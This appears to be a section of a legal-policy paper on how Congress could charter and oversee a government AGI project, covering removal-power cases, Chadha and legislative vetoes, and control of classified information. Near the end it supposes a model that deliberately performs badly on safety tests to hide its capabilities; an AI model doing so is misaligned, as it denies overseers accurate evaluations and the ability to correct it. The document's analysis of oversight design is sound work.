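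Five directors of the United States Institute of Peace sued over their removal and won in May. Judge Beryl Howell ordered their reinstatement and called Trump's actions a "gross usurpation of power," according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules Trump lacks authority* (2025). The federal appeals court in Washington suspended her order six weeks later. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025), three judges found that the institute was part of the government and that its directors' protection from removal was probably unconstitutional. They pointed to its work on ceasefires and peace talks in Gaza, the Philippines and Afghanistan. They also treated its grants and training for foreigners as a use of American "soft power" that the president must be able to control.

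This decision weakens the case for a protected research corporation. The institute had no power over private parties, but the judges found that it exercised substantial executive power because its work affected foreign policy. An AGI project would affect foreign policy far more. The decision was preliminary, though, and came a year before Roberts wrote about bodies without executive power. The institute's directors could now argue that *Slaughter* leaves room for protecting them from removal.

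They had not regained control by the autumn of 2026. A different panel of the D.C. Circuit refused in November 2025 to lift part of the stay. The next month the administration put Trump's name on the building while the case continued, AP reported in *Trump is fighting the Institute of Peace in court*. By September the dispute included a request to stop the administration from permanently carving the name into the headquarters, as described in Fayaz's *Another DC institution battles Trump over putting his name on building* (2026). The appeals court blocked the carving on September 30 but left the administration in charge, according to *The Court Blocked the Carving* (2026), an automated comparison of press coverage by The Stochastic Parrot.

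The takeover was easy partly because cabinet secretaries had automatic seats and could act as the whole board once Trump dismissed everyone else. An AGI charter could leave such officials off the board, set a quorum that they could not meet alone, and forbid the transfer of model weights or data centers without an act of Congress. These rules do not restrict dismissal, so they should have a better chance of surviving in court.

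The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which passed federal money to local stations, had more success in court. Trump tried to dismiss three of its directors in April 2025, and Judge Randolph Moss refused to block the dismissals that June. He found that Trump probably had the authority, because the statute did not forbid the dismissals and local nonprofit law generally lets whoever appoints a director remove that director. But he also found that Congress had meant to stop the president "from directing, supervising, or controlling the Corporation," according to the corporation's *Court Recognizes CPB's Independence; Board Members Remain* (2025).

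The corporation had meanwhile changed its bylaws so that nobody, including the president, could remove a director without a two-thirds vote of the other directors. Sullivan (2025), in *DC Judge Won't Intervene In CPB Board Firings*, noted that this protected members from then on. Stempel reported for Reuters that the three could keep their seats. Moss also observed that a president could not replace directors alone, since the Senate had to confirm the new ones. He did not decide the larger question of the corporation's relationship to the government (Bloomberg Law, *Corporation for Public Broadcasting Fails to Stop Firings*, 2025). The administration sued to remove the three directors.

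At Trump's request, Republicans in Congress then ended the corporation's funding by rescinding $1.1 billion that summer (Nover, *Corporation for Public Broadcasting, gutted of federal funds, votes to dissolve*, 2026). In January 2026 the directors voted to close it rather than leave an empty organization in existence (MPR News, *Corporation for Public Broadcasting votes itself out of existence*, 2026). Bylaws might delay a president's takeover of an AGI corporation, but they would not help if the president also had a majority in Congress. Income from selling AI services would make the AGI corporation less dependent on annual votes, but it would also weaken Congress's control of the money.

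The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) has much less legal protection. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed its chairman, Arthur Morgan, in 1938. Morgan argued that under the statute the president could remove him only for making political appointments, and that otherwise only Congress could, but an appeals court ruled against him in *Morgan v. TVA* (1940). In 2020 Trump dismissed two directors over a plan to outsource technology jobs, and the TVA soon dropped the plan. He dismissed three more in 2025, which left the board without the five members it needed for major decisions. After the Senate confirmed new directors, the board voted in February 2026 to keep open two coal plants that the TVA had planned to close. The TVA earns its own revenue by selling electricity, but this did not prevent a president from changing its policy by changing its board.

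A president who controls a board still has to follow the statute that created it. Trump's allies filled the board of the Kennedy Center, a performing arts center in Washington, and added his name to the building. Judge Christopher Cooper ruled that only Congress could rename it, and in June 2026 he declined to pause an order to take the name down, the Miami Herald reported. In September he stopped the board from trying again, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Kennedy Center board cannot put Trump's name on building again*. A specific rule for the AGI corporation, such as "no use by any political campaign", could therefore be more durable than independent directors. But the Kennedy Center case had an unusual plaintiff, Representative Joyce Beatty, who sits on the board by law, and a secret AGI project might have no similar insider willing to sue.

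### Comsat and the weapons laboratories as models

Congress created Comsat in 1962 to build a commercial satellite network. Half of its initial shares went to telephone and telegraph companies and half to the public. Chemerinsky's encyclopedia entry *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp* lists Comsat among the government-created corporations that *Lebron* makes subject to the Constitution. But shareholders elected most of Comsat's directors, so on a strict reading of Scalia's test it was private. Chemerinsky's reading fits the Corporation for Public Broadcasting better, because the president chose its directors.

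A president could dismiss few of the directors of an AGI company modeled on Comsat, and with enough private investment the company would not depend on Congress for money. But it would be harder to hold to a public purpose, because its directors would answer to investors, who might want faster deployment than a cautious government did. The president also kept considerable influence over Comsat. The 1962 law had the president supervise its dealings with foreign governments, and the company depended on NASA for launches. It also acted under government instructions when it represented the United States in Intelsat, an international satellite consortium.

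The nuclear weapons laboratories combine government ownership with private management. The University of California ran Los Alamos for the government from 1943 to 2006, and a company the university formed with Texas A&M and the research organization Battelle has run it since 2018. The government owns the site and the weapons designs and decides what the laboratory works on. The scientists work for the contractor, so a president cannot dismiss them directly.

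This arrangement protects scientific judgment better than it limits presidential power. Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories assess whether the nuclear stockpile is safe and reliable, and whether any problem requires an explosive test. A 2002 law requires the secretaries of defense and energy to send those assessments to the president unchanged, and the president must forward them to Congress. An AGI charter could copy this procedure for safety assessments of each new model. But if the charter gave the government the weights and computers, officials could deploy a model even after the contractor reported that it was dangerous.

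### Contracts, export controls and shares

Even a president who cannot dismiss a company's directors can influence them, most directly through the company's contract to run a laboratory. The Department of Energy opened the Los Alamos contract to competition after a series of security and management failures, and the University of California could keep a role only by joining a partnership. A president could use the same power against an AGI contractor whose safety reports were unwelcome. A longer contract with a large payment for early termination would make this more expensive, but courts usually award a contractor money rather than the right to continue the work. The president could also deny security clearances to the contractor's staff.

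Grants give presidents similar influence over private organizations. In May 2025, Trump issued an order to stop federal funding for NPR and PBS. According to *NPR v. Trump* (2026), the order extended beyond the Corporation for Public Broadcasting to all federal agencies, and affected money for emergency broadcasting and for journalists' safety in war zones. The judge described it as "another lever in the President's arsenal" for punishing or silencing speech he disliked. One order could also reach every federal customer of an AGI corporation, so having several might not make it less vulnerable than having a single sponsor.

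Export controls would be just as effective against a corporation with foreign customers or staff. In June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to shut off two models without any change in its management. A charter could exempt the project from such controls or require a court to approve them, though a president would object strongly to any limit on the power to keep dangerous models from foreigners.

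A share can give a president a veto over a company's decisions. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a single "golden share" with vetoes over matters such as moving the headquarters and closing plants. The company's governing documents gave those vetoes to Trump while he was in office. A few months later, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the administration objected. A president who negotiated a similar share in an AI developer could gain a veto over who received access to a model. For clause 4 to keep daily decisions away from the White House, Congress would have to forbid side agreements of this kind as well as set how directors are chosen.

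## INS v. Chadha: whether Congress can veto a project's decisions

Clause 5 of the example charter gives Congress a veto by requiring two committees to approve before the project deploys its strongest model. Neither the president nor the full House and Senate takes part in the decision. Congress wrote similar provisions into law for half a century, until the Supreme Court struck one down in INS v. Chadha, a deportation case.

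### The House vote against Jagdish Chadha

Jagdish Rai Chadha, who was from Kenya, stayed in the United States after his student visa expired in 1972. Two years later, an immigration judge suspended his deportation because he had good character and would suffer extreme hardship if he had to leave. The attorney general had to report such suspensions to Congress, and either house could cancel one by resolution. In December 1975, days before the deadline, the House canceled the suspensions of Chadha and five other people. It held no debate or recorded vote, and members had no printed copy of the resolution.

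In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), seven Supreme Court justices ruled for Chadha. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress can legislate only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president to sign or veto. He treated the House's vote as legislation because it changed the rights of people outside Congress. The vote meant that Chadha, who could otherwise have stayed in the country, had to leave. The Constitution expressly names the few cases in which one house can act alone, such as impeachment by the House and the confirmation of officials by the Senate. Burger accepted that the veto was convenient, but wrote that the framers "ranked other values higher than efficiency."

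An approval under clause 5 would also change what people outside Congress may do, so it would almost certainly count as legislation. Two weeks after *Chadha*, the justices affirmed a ruling against a two-house veto because it also bypassed the president. Two committees have a weaker claim to make law than two houses. Justice Lewis Powell would have decided *Chadha* on the narrower ground that the House had acted like a court by judging one person's case. A veto over AGI deployment might have survived his test, but no other justice joined him.

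Justice Byron White argued in dissent that the ruling left Congress with a "Hobson's choice." It could try to write laws detailed enough to cover every future circumstance, or leave the decisions to the executive branch. Nearly 200 statutes contained a legislative veto, including laws on war powers, arms sales and nuclear exports, and presidents had often accepted the veto in exchange for broad authority. White also asked why agencies could make binding rules without a vote in either house if Congress could not reserve the power to check those rules. His argument applies well to AGI, since no legislator can write precise deployment rules for a model that nobody has built. But no other justice joined his dissent. Justice Rehnquist dissented separately, arguing that Congress would not have let the attorney general suspend deportations without the veto, so if the veto was invalid, the power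 to suspend deportations was too.

The remedy in *Chadha* also endangers clause 5. The justices struck out the veto but left in place the attorney general's power to suspend deportations. They did the same with an airline law in *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987), and lower courts have generally followed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026). If the charter allowed deployment "with the approval of" two committees, a court might strike the approval requirement and keep the permission to deploy. A president would not need to go to court first. The project could cite *Chadha* and deploy the model, and the committees would then have to find someone with standing to sue.

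### Giving the veto to an official or a board

Congress might try to give the decision to a technical expert it trusts. The Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) rules out the obvious candidate, the comptroller general, because Congress can remove that official, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The deficit law in that case let the comptroller general decide on spending cuts that the president then had to order. Congress could remove the comptroller general only for reasons such as inefficiency or neglect of duty, but the justices thought those words could cover almost any departure from Congress's wishes. For the same reason, the charter could not require a GAO safety certificate before deployment.

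Congress tried a board instead when it transferred Washington's two federal airports to a regional authority in 1986. Some House members worried that the authority would shift flights from National Airport, a few miles from the Capitol, to distant Dulles. The law therefore created a board of nine members of Congress who could veto the authority's budget, regulations and building plans. The law described them as serving "in their individual capacities" as representatives of airport users, but didn't require them to use the airports. Eight had to come from committees that dealt with transportation or spending.

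People living under the flight paths sued and won 6–3 at the Supreme Court in *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991). Justice John Paul Stevens saw no need to decide whether the board's power was executive or legislative. Agents of Congress could not hold executive power, and Congress could use legislative power only by passing a law.

Congress then replaced the board's veto with a right to make recommendations, but the airports had to wait while the board and Congress considered them. A federal appeals court struck down that version too, because the board could choose to prolong the delay by sending a matter to Congress, and the airports could not override the board. Clause 5 would therefore fail if the approval came from committees, one house, both houses without the president, a board of legislators, or an official Congress can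 remove. Even a power to pause a deployment would be legally risky if legislators could decide case by case when to use it.

The airports law contained a version of the lapse clause that Congress could use to back up the safety board. If a court struck down the veto, the authority could no longer make any decision the veto had covered. This provision helped the neighbors establish standing, because a ruling against the veto would also block the building plan they opposed.

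### Committee approvals after Chadha

Congress has kept passing legislative vetoes despite the ruling, with nearly 1,000 new ones by the end of 2013, according to a survey cited by the Congressional Research Service (CRS). One- and two-house vetoes have fallen out of use, according to CRS's *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha* (2005), but committee vetoes have continued. CRS's *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* (2005) describes agencies asking committees for approval before moving certain funds within an account. Presidents have objected to such provisions when signing bills, but an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation argues that the most important ones still work in practice.

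Agencies comply because they need funding from the same committees every year. If an official ignores a committee over a small transfer, the next spending bill may give the agency less money or set stricter conditions. The director of an AGI project would have similar reasons to consult the committees about a new data center or a change in the testing schedule.

The incentive would be much weaker for the decision in clause 5. A president who believed that one deployment would settle a race with a rival state would care little about next year's budget and could order the director to go ahead. The committees could then rely only on custom. Informal approval is useful for routine decisions, but Congress should not count on it for a decision this large.

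### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The best example of what a committee can achieve is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946 to oversee the new Atomic Energy Commission. It had nine members from each house. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* calls it the only permanent joint committee in modern times with authority over legislation. All bills on atomic energy went to it, and it saw secret data that other committees did not.

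By law, the commission had to keep the joint committee "fully and currently informed." In 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's work on atomic energy. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out only after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

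From 1951, the commission also had to submit certain plans to the joint committee and wait 30 days before acting, starting with plans to share secret nuclear data with other countries. The committee often got its way without blocking anything, because it learned of decisions while officials were still making them. Its senators also influenced appointments. They supported John McCone as chairman only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the commission.

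A modern charter could lawfully recreate the joint committee, its expert staff and the 30-day wait. It could also repeat the duty to inform the committee, although presidents dispute how far Congress can compel the disclosure of secrets. But these powers worked partly because the executive branch seldom resisted. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the commission under President Eisenhower, did resist, withholding information he considered confidential advice to the president. A later chair, Dixie Lee Ray, reorganized the commission's staff in 1973 without the committee's consent.

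The joint committee's record also raises doubt about whether a committee would slow an AGI project, because this one usually wanted to go faster. One scholar reported that it had received credit for the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, and its members pressed a cautious commission to expand its programs. By the 1970s, critics thought it was too close to the nuclear industry to deal with safety or the spread of nuclear technology, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Members of an AGI committee might also become attached to the project they oversaw, especially if it brought data centers and jobs to their states, and might then approve every model the president wanted to deploy.

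### Disapproval resolutions and the 2019 border emergency

Congress can lawfully replace clause 5 in several ways. They differ mainly in what happens if it does nothing.

| Substitute for clause 5 | If Congress does nothing | What it takes to stop a deployment the president wants |
|---|---|---|
| Joint resolution of disapproval | Deployment goes ahead | Two-thirds of both houses |
| Waiting period after notice | Deployment goes ahead when the period ends | Two-thirds of both houses, before the period ends |
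| Approval by a new law | Deployment remains illegal | One house declining to pass the law |
| Authority that expires | Authority ends on the set date | One house declining to renew it |

A joint resolution of disapproval satisfies *Chadha* because it goes to the president like any bill. But the president can veto it, and presumably would if it blocked a deployment the White House had proposed. Overriding the veto requires two-thirds of the members voting in each house, so if everyone votes, the president needs the support of only 34 senators or 146 representatives to protect the deployment.

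President Trump asked Congress for $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border, and Congress provided $1.375 billion. In February 2019 he declared a national emergency so that he could also use military construction money. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 had originally let the two houses end an emergency without the president's signature. After *Chadha*, Congress amended it to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

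The House voted 245–182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed 59–41, with twelve Republicans in favor. Under the 1976 text, those votes would have ended the emergency. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248–181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds. Congress passed a second resolution that autumn, but Trump vetoed it and the override failed again.

Disapproval resolutions are more useful after a change of president, because the new president may want to sign them. Congress has overturned a number of regulations this way. This would be a poor remedy for a dangerous model, which could have been in use for months by the time the new president took office.

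### Waiting periods

A waiting period requires the project to notify Congress and then wait, perhaps for 30 or 60 days. In *Chadha*, the Supreme Court cited such provisions with approval. A fixed period is legally secure, even if it counts only days when Congress is in session. It is less certain whether Congress may let its own later votes extend the wait, as some statutes do.

Waiting periods can lead a president to change plans even when Congress lacks the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. The law on arms sales requires the president to notify Congress and wait, which gives Congress time to pass a joint resolution of disapproval. In 1986 both houses voted to block President Reagan's sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia, and he vetoed their resolution. To win enough votes to sustain the veto, he dropped shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the sale. The Senate then fell one vote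 short of an override. In the AGI project, a president might similarly accept tighter limits on a model's use to keep the support of 34 senators, enough to sustain a veto.

The charter would have to specify what the project may do during the waiting period. If staff could use the new model for the project's own research, the model might help build a successor before Congress had finished reviewing the original. A ban on all use except safety testing would prevent this.

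### Approval laws and expiring authority

The closest lawful equivalent to clause 5 is a ban on deploying the strongest model until Congress passes a law approving it. The president would probably sign that law, having asked for it, so the difficult step would be getting it through both houses. Congress already requires an approving law for some agreements to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries, and it passed one for India in 2008.

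The main constitutional objection comes from a debate over the REINS Act, a bill that would require Congress to approve every major regulation. Critics argue that one house could block a regulation by refusing to approve it, which would be the kind of veto *Chadha* forbids. Supporters reply that a house that declines to pass a law does not change the law. No court has settled the question because the bill has never been enacted. The Congressional Research Service suggests that approval requirements are safer when the executive branch is truly proposing an action than when it already has authority to take it.

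The charter's wording could therefore decide the case. It should authorize the project to train and test its strongest model, but not to deploy it. The president would then have to ask Congress for a new power, and if a court struck down the approval procedure, no permission to deploy would remain. As with clause 1, a president would have the best argument for ignoring the ban if it kept a finished system from commanders during a war.

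Congress would also have to choose its voting rules. Under ordinary Senate procedure, 41 senators can usually prevent a vote, so a minority could block a model that most of Congress supported. Many statutes avoid this with a fast-track procedure that limits debate and forces a vote by a set date. But these procedures are internal rules, and either house can change its own at any time.

Congress might also use expiring authority on a larger scale by authorizing the whole project for two years, after which it would have to stop training and deployment unless a new law renewed it. Even valued national security powers can lapse this way. In March 2020 the FBI lost an expanded power to collect business records in terrorism and spying cases because the House and Senate had not agreed on a renewal, although investigations already under way could continue to use it. A charter would similarly need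 to specify whether models already in service could stay in use after the project's authority expired.

An expiry date is fixed in advance, regardless of when a dangerous model will be ready. A president could deploy one the week before the charter expires, then warn Congress that ending the project would endanger everyone who had come to rely on it. An approval law would work well alongside an expiry date, because it is better suited to a single decision, while the expiry date gives Congress regular chances to revise the whole charter.

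### Whether Congress is too slow for a race

Suppose a rival's AI begins breaking into American power networks during the August recess. The project has a model that could defend them, but the charter forbids its use until both houses vote. Members would have to return to Washington, read classified test results and agree on a text while the attack continued. Even without an attack, other business or one house's demand for an unrelated concession might delay the vote by a few weeks, which could matter in a close race.

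In *Chadha*, Burger wrote that neither Congress nor the president may avoid the Constitution's procedures because they are slow. That legal answer would help little during an attack, but Congress can move quickly when it has to. It declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor, and both houses authorized force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But the 2001 authorization was 60 words long, and presidents relied on it for two decades against groups that it did not name. A hurried approval of an AI model could be just as broad.

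Most deployments would be foreseeable, though, because training and testing a frontier model takes months. The project could send its proposal to Congress when training began and add test results as they arrived. The charter could also combine a waiting period with a fast-track approval, so Congress could let an urgent deployment go ahead early.

For emergencies, the charter could extend the 30-day waiver suggested for clause 1 to unapproved models. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 sets a similar limit of 60 days on hostilities that Congress has not authorized. In 2011 the Obama administration continued air operations over Libya past that limit by arguing that they did not amount to "hostilities." The charter should therefore tie the exception to facts that are harder to reinterpret, such as an attack in progress on listed types of infrastructure. It should also require the model to stay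 on the project's own computers, because Congress could not recall copies from other networks when the 30 days ran out.

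## Navy v. Egan: who controls information about a secret project

Congress cannot give two committees a veto over deployment, but clause 6 of the example charter only requires the project to report fully to them, including on classified work. Presidents have long claimed a constitutional power to decide who sees national security secrets, and their lawyers often base the claim on Navy v. Egan, a 1988 Supreme Court decision about a laborer at a submarine base.

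### How classification works

Most of the government's secrecy rules come from the president rather than Congress. Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels of classification. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment. But the officials who enforce that rule work for the president, who can also rewrite the order.

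To read a classified document, an official needs a clearance, which follows a background investigation, and a "need to know," meaning that the official's job requires the information. Managers of a special access program restrict access further by keeping a list of everyone they have admitted, and they sometimes conceal that the program exists. An AGI project would probably contain several such programs, so the engineers who trained a model might never learn how well it did in tests of cyberattack or weapons design.

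Because of their office, members of Congress need no clearance to see classified information, but their aides do. Few legislators could interpret a frontier model's test results without expert staff, so a president who controls staff clearances has some control over what the committees understand.

### What the Supreme Court decided in Egan

Thomas Egan began work in 1981 at a Navy facility in Bremerton, Washington, that serviced nuclear-armed Trident submarines. The Navy denied him a security clearance because he had convictions for assault and for having a gun as a felon, had not disclosed two earlier firearms convictions, and had admitted past drinking problems. Every job at the facility was sensitive, so he lost his job. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals.

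The Supreme Court ruled against Egan by five votes to three in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Justice Blackmun described the "narrow question" as whether a statute let the board review the reasons for denying a clearance, and concluded that it did not. The board could check that the job required a clearance and that the Navy had followed the proper procedures, but it could not second-guess the Navy's prediction about whether Egan would keep secrets.

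Blackmun also wrote, more broadly, that a president's authority to classify information and control access to it comes mainly from the role of commander in chief and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant." Three pages later he wrote that courts have been reluctant to intrude on national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise."

A president's lawyers would use the first passage against clause 6, arguing that Congress cannot limit a power that comes from the Constitution. Congress's lawyers would answer with the second. Fisher (2009), a constitutional specialist at the Law Library of Congress, sides with Congress in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*. He argues that the case was about what Congress had intended in a statute, and that the opinion went beyond that question to discuss Article II. His study covered more than 180 later decisions,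 according to the Federation of American Scientists. Even the government's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument that limiting the board to reviewing procedure was "the most plausible reading of the statutory text."

Fisher's reading is the better one. A president who can act without a statute does not necessarily have the power to defy one, as the steel seizure case shows. *Egan* also concerned an employee's clearance, not Congress's access to information. But Justice Department lawyers would give the project its first legal advice on what to send the committees, and they have good reason to prefer the broad reading. In a related dispute in October 2026, D.C. Circuit judges pressed a government lawyer to say where a president's authority over official documents ends. The White House was trying to do away with the Presidential Records Act, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions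 Trump Records Ownership Claim*.

### Secrecy laws that Congress has already passed

Congress has regulated secrets since the start of the nuclear age. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data for information on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons and the production of their nuclear material. This information is secret from the moment anyone, even a private scientist, creates it until the government releases it. The 1954 version of the Act also regulates who may see the data and how officials declassify it. Presidents have worked within these rules for decades, which makes it harder to argue that Congress has no say over secrets.

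A different statute covers covert actions, operations to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. The president must approve each one in writing and normally report it to the House and Senate intelligence committees before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight," the two party leaders in each house and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee.

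Congress tightened this law in 1991 because of the Iran-Contra affair. President Reagan had approved arms sales to Iran in January 1986 and directed the CIA not to tell Congress, which learned of them from the press that November. The law at the time required "timely" notice, and Justice Department lawyers argued that the word gave the president almost unlimited discretion. The current law still uses the word "timely" for cases where the president gives no advance notice.

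A president might be able to use the Gang of Eight procedure if the project's AI secretly disabled a rival's data centers. The procedure would not allow the president to restrict test results to eight people, because testing a model in an American laboratory is not a covert action. The defense secretary has more latitude and, for the Defense Department's most sensitive special access programs, can waive the usual reports and brief only the senior members of the defense committees. The charter should state that this waiver does not apply to clause 6. Otherwise, the president could avoid full reporting by moving the project to the Pentagon.

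Congress has also given intelligence employees a way to bring complaints to it. Under a 1998 law, an employee with an "urgent concern" can complain to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, on Justice Department advice that it did not qualify as an urgent concern. The committees found out because the inspector general told them it existed. Congressional leaders did not see even a redacted version of a May 2025 complaint about Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard until February 2026. Gabbard's office called the allegations baseless.

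Congress has also received uneven notice of military operations. Before American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the administration alerted Republican leaders but did not brief the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Mark Warner and Jim Himes. In January 2026, it told Congress about the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, only after the raid had begun. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said earlier notice would have endangered the mission. The covert action law probably did not apply to either operation, because the government openly acknowledged both.

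The aftermath of the Iran strikes is a closer parallel to clause 6. An early intelligence assessment leaked to the press. It suggested that the bombing had set Iran's nuclear program back by only months, which contradicted Trump's claims of success. The White House then planned to share less classified information with Congress. A president could react the same way to a leaked test report that cast doubt on the safety of the project's best model.

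### What Congress knew about the Manhattan Project

Congressional leaders received no proper briefing on the Manhattan Project until it was well under way. In February 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and the science adviser Vannevar Bush met House Speaker Sam Rayburn and the two party leaders in the House. They described the weapon, the fear that Germany might build one first, and the money the project needed. Four senators heard a similar account in June. Seven of the 531 members of Congress therefore knew what Congress was paying for through disguised budget items.

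Senator Harry Truman was not among them, although he chaired the committee that investigated waste in war production. In June 1943 he asked Stimson about a huge plant under construction in Washington State. Stimson replied that the plant was part of an important secret development, and Truman agreed to stop asking. He received a full account of the bomb only in April 1945, after he became president. The next month, five members of the House Appropriations Committee toured the project's site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, after one of them threatened to question the spending in public.

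These members learned enough from the briefings to approve money but not enough to judge the project's decisions, and none of them had a say in how the United States would use the bomb. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy gained its legal right to information only after the war. Clause 6 is meant to establish a similar right before an AGI project begins. Congress would have to pass it while the project still needed legislation, because its bargaining power would shrink once the president had a working system.

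### The clearance revocations of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the security clearances of a list of opponents and critics, including Joe Biden and New York attorney general Letitia James. That August he revoked the clearances of 37 more current and former officials. A year later the administration revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, after claiming Kendall had disclosed sensitive information about a jet that Qatar had given Trump. Kendall denied disclosing anything classified and said he would sue (Newsday, *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration*, 2026).

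His lawyer, Mark Zaid, had also been on the March 2025 list. Zaid had represented the whistleblower in the 2019 Ukraine affair. The government admitted that it had revoked Zaid's clearance without its usual individual review. In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the revocation. He accepted that courts may not decide whether a particular person deserves a clearance, but he held that they may examine the method officials used, and that the government had probably punished Zaid for representing his clients. His order still let the government revoke the clearance through normal procedures for an unrelated reason, according to PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*.

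Four other judges in Washington struck down orders that targeted clearances at law firms Trump disliked, among other penalties. The government appealed those rulings together. At argument in May 2026, its lawyer said that courts could not review such an order even if it covered all Catholics or Jews, according to Curriden (2026), in *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals*. The government took the same position on a president who revoked a clearance because its holder refused to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Foretek (2026), in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*. The firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, replied that Trump had skipped the 13-step analysis that officials normally use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026).

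Judges outside Washington may be less receptive. In June 2026 a federal judge in Florida refused to hear a claim that officials had used the clearance process for "an ideological purge" (Volokh 2026, *Plaintiff Can't Litigate Claim That "Security Clearance Process" Was Used*). The government had appealed in Zaid's case, but the docket listed no appeal ruling by late July (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*).

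These cases matter to an AGI project because a president could use clearances to get around protection from dismissal. A safety inspector without a clearance might keep the title and salary but could not enter the laboratory or read a test report. The same method would work against a safety board member or the committees' technical staff. A suit like Zaid's would help these people only if officials had skipped the usual procedures, which a careful administration would not do.

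Congress may be able to provide stronger protection. In *Lee v. Garland*, the D.C. Circuit refused to hear an FBI employee's claim that the bureau had revoked his clearance because of his race, national origin and speech. But Judge Katsas (2024), who wrote the opinion, said that courts lacked standards for reviewing such decisions "at least absent congressional action to restrict executive discretion in this area." The charter could therefore list the permitted grounds for revoking a project clearance, require written reasons, and let a court review them in secret. ACLU of D.C. (2026) argues in a brief supporting Zaid that Congress's existing clearance laws show that the president's power has limits. No appeals court has approved this kind of judicial review, and the government would certainly cite Blackmun's first passage against it.

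### What eight members could do with an alarming test result

The hardest case for clause 6 is a result the president wants to hide. For example, the project might find that its newest model deliberately performs badly on safety tests to conceal what it can do. The president could then classify the finding, place it in a special access program, and tell only the Gang of Eight, in person, without staff or notes. This would violate clause 6 because most members of the two committees would learn nothing. The eight members who were told would have to decide what to do about it.

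Senator Jay Rockefeller faced a similar problem in 2003, after a limited briefing on the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult staff, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program. He locked a copy of the letter in a Senate safe, and the program continued.

Members of Congress have more legal freedom to discuss secret programs than Rockefeller used. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause prevents prosecutors and courts from punishing them for what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing and placed them in its record. The Supreme Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that prosecutors could not question him about the hearing,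 but that the clause did not cover his arrangement with a private publisher. One of the eight could therefore describe the test result on the House or Senate floor without risking prison, but the clause would not protect a member who gave it to a reporter.

The clause does not stop a member's own chamber from disciplining them, and a president could respond to a disclosure by cutting off further briefings. Custom is also a strong restraint. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he did not reveal the interpretation. The public learned the details in 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a government contractor.

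The members could also act without telling the public. A senator can force the Senate into closed session if one colleague seconds the motion, as Harry Reid did in 2005 over intelligence on Iraq. Four of the eight are senators, so two of them could present the result to the whole Senate even if the other two objected. The House generally needs a majority vote to go into closed session. Each intelligence committee can vote to publish classified information, but if the president objects, the full chamber decides.

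A committee could subpoena the project's director to get the underlying data. A director who refused on the president's orders would have little reason to fear a criminal contempt charge, because the Justice Department would have to bring it. The committee could sue, but that takes time. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021.

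A subpoena to a private supplier might work better, since the company may have its own copies and less reason to resist. In the 1970s a House subcommittee sought AT&T's records of national security wiretaps, and the Justice Department sued to stop the company from complying. In 1977 the D.C. Circuit rejected both branches' claims to absolute authority and pushed them to negotiate. The charter could require cloud companies to keep copies of test records so that the project's managers could not destroy the only set.

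### The state secrets privilege

Lawsuits by engineers or suppliers would face another obstacle, the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court if its disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognized the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a suit by the widows of three civilians who died when an Air Force bomber crashed. The Air Force said the accident report might reveal secret equipment, and the Court accepted this without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures but not how the secret equipment worked.

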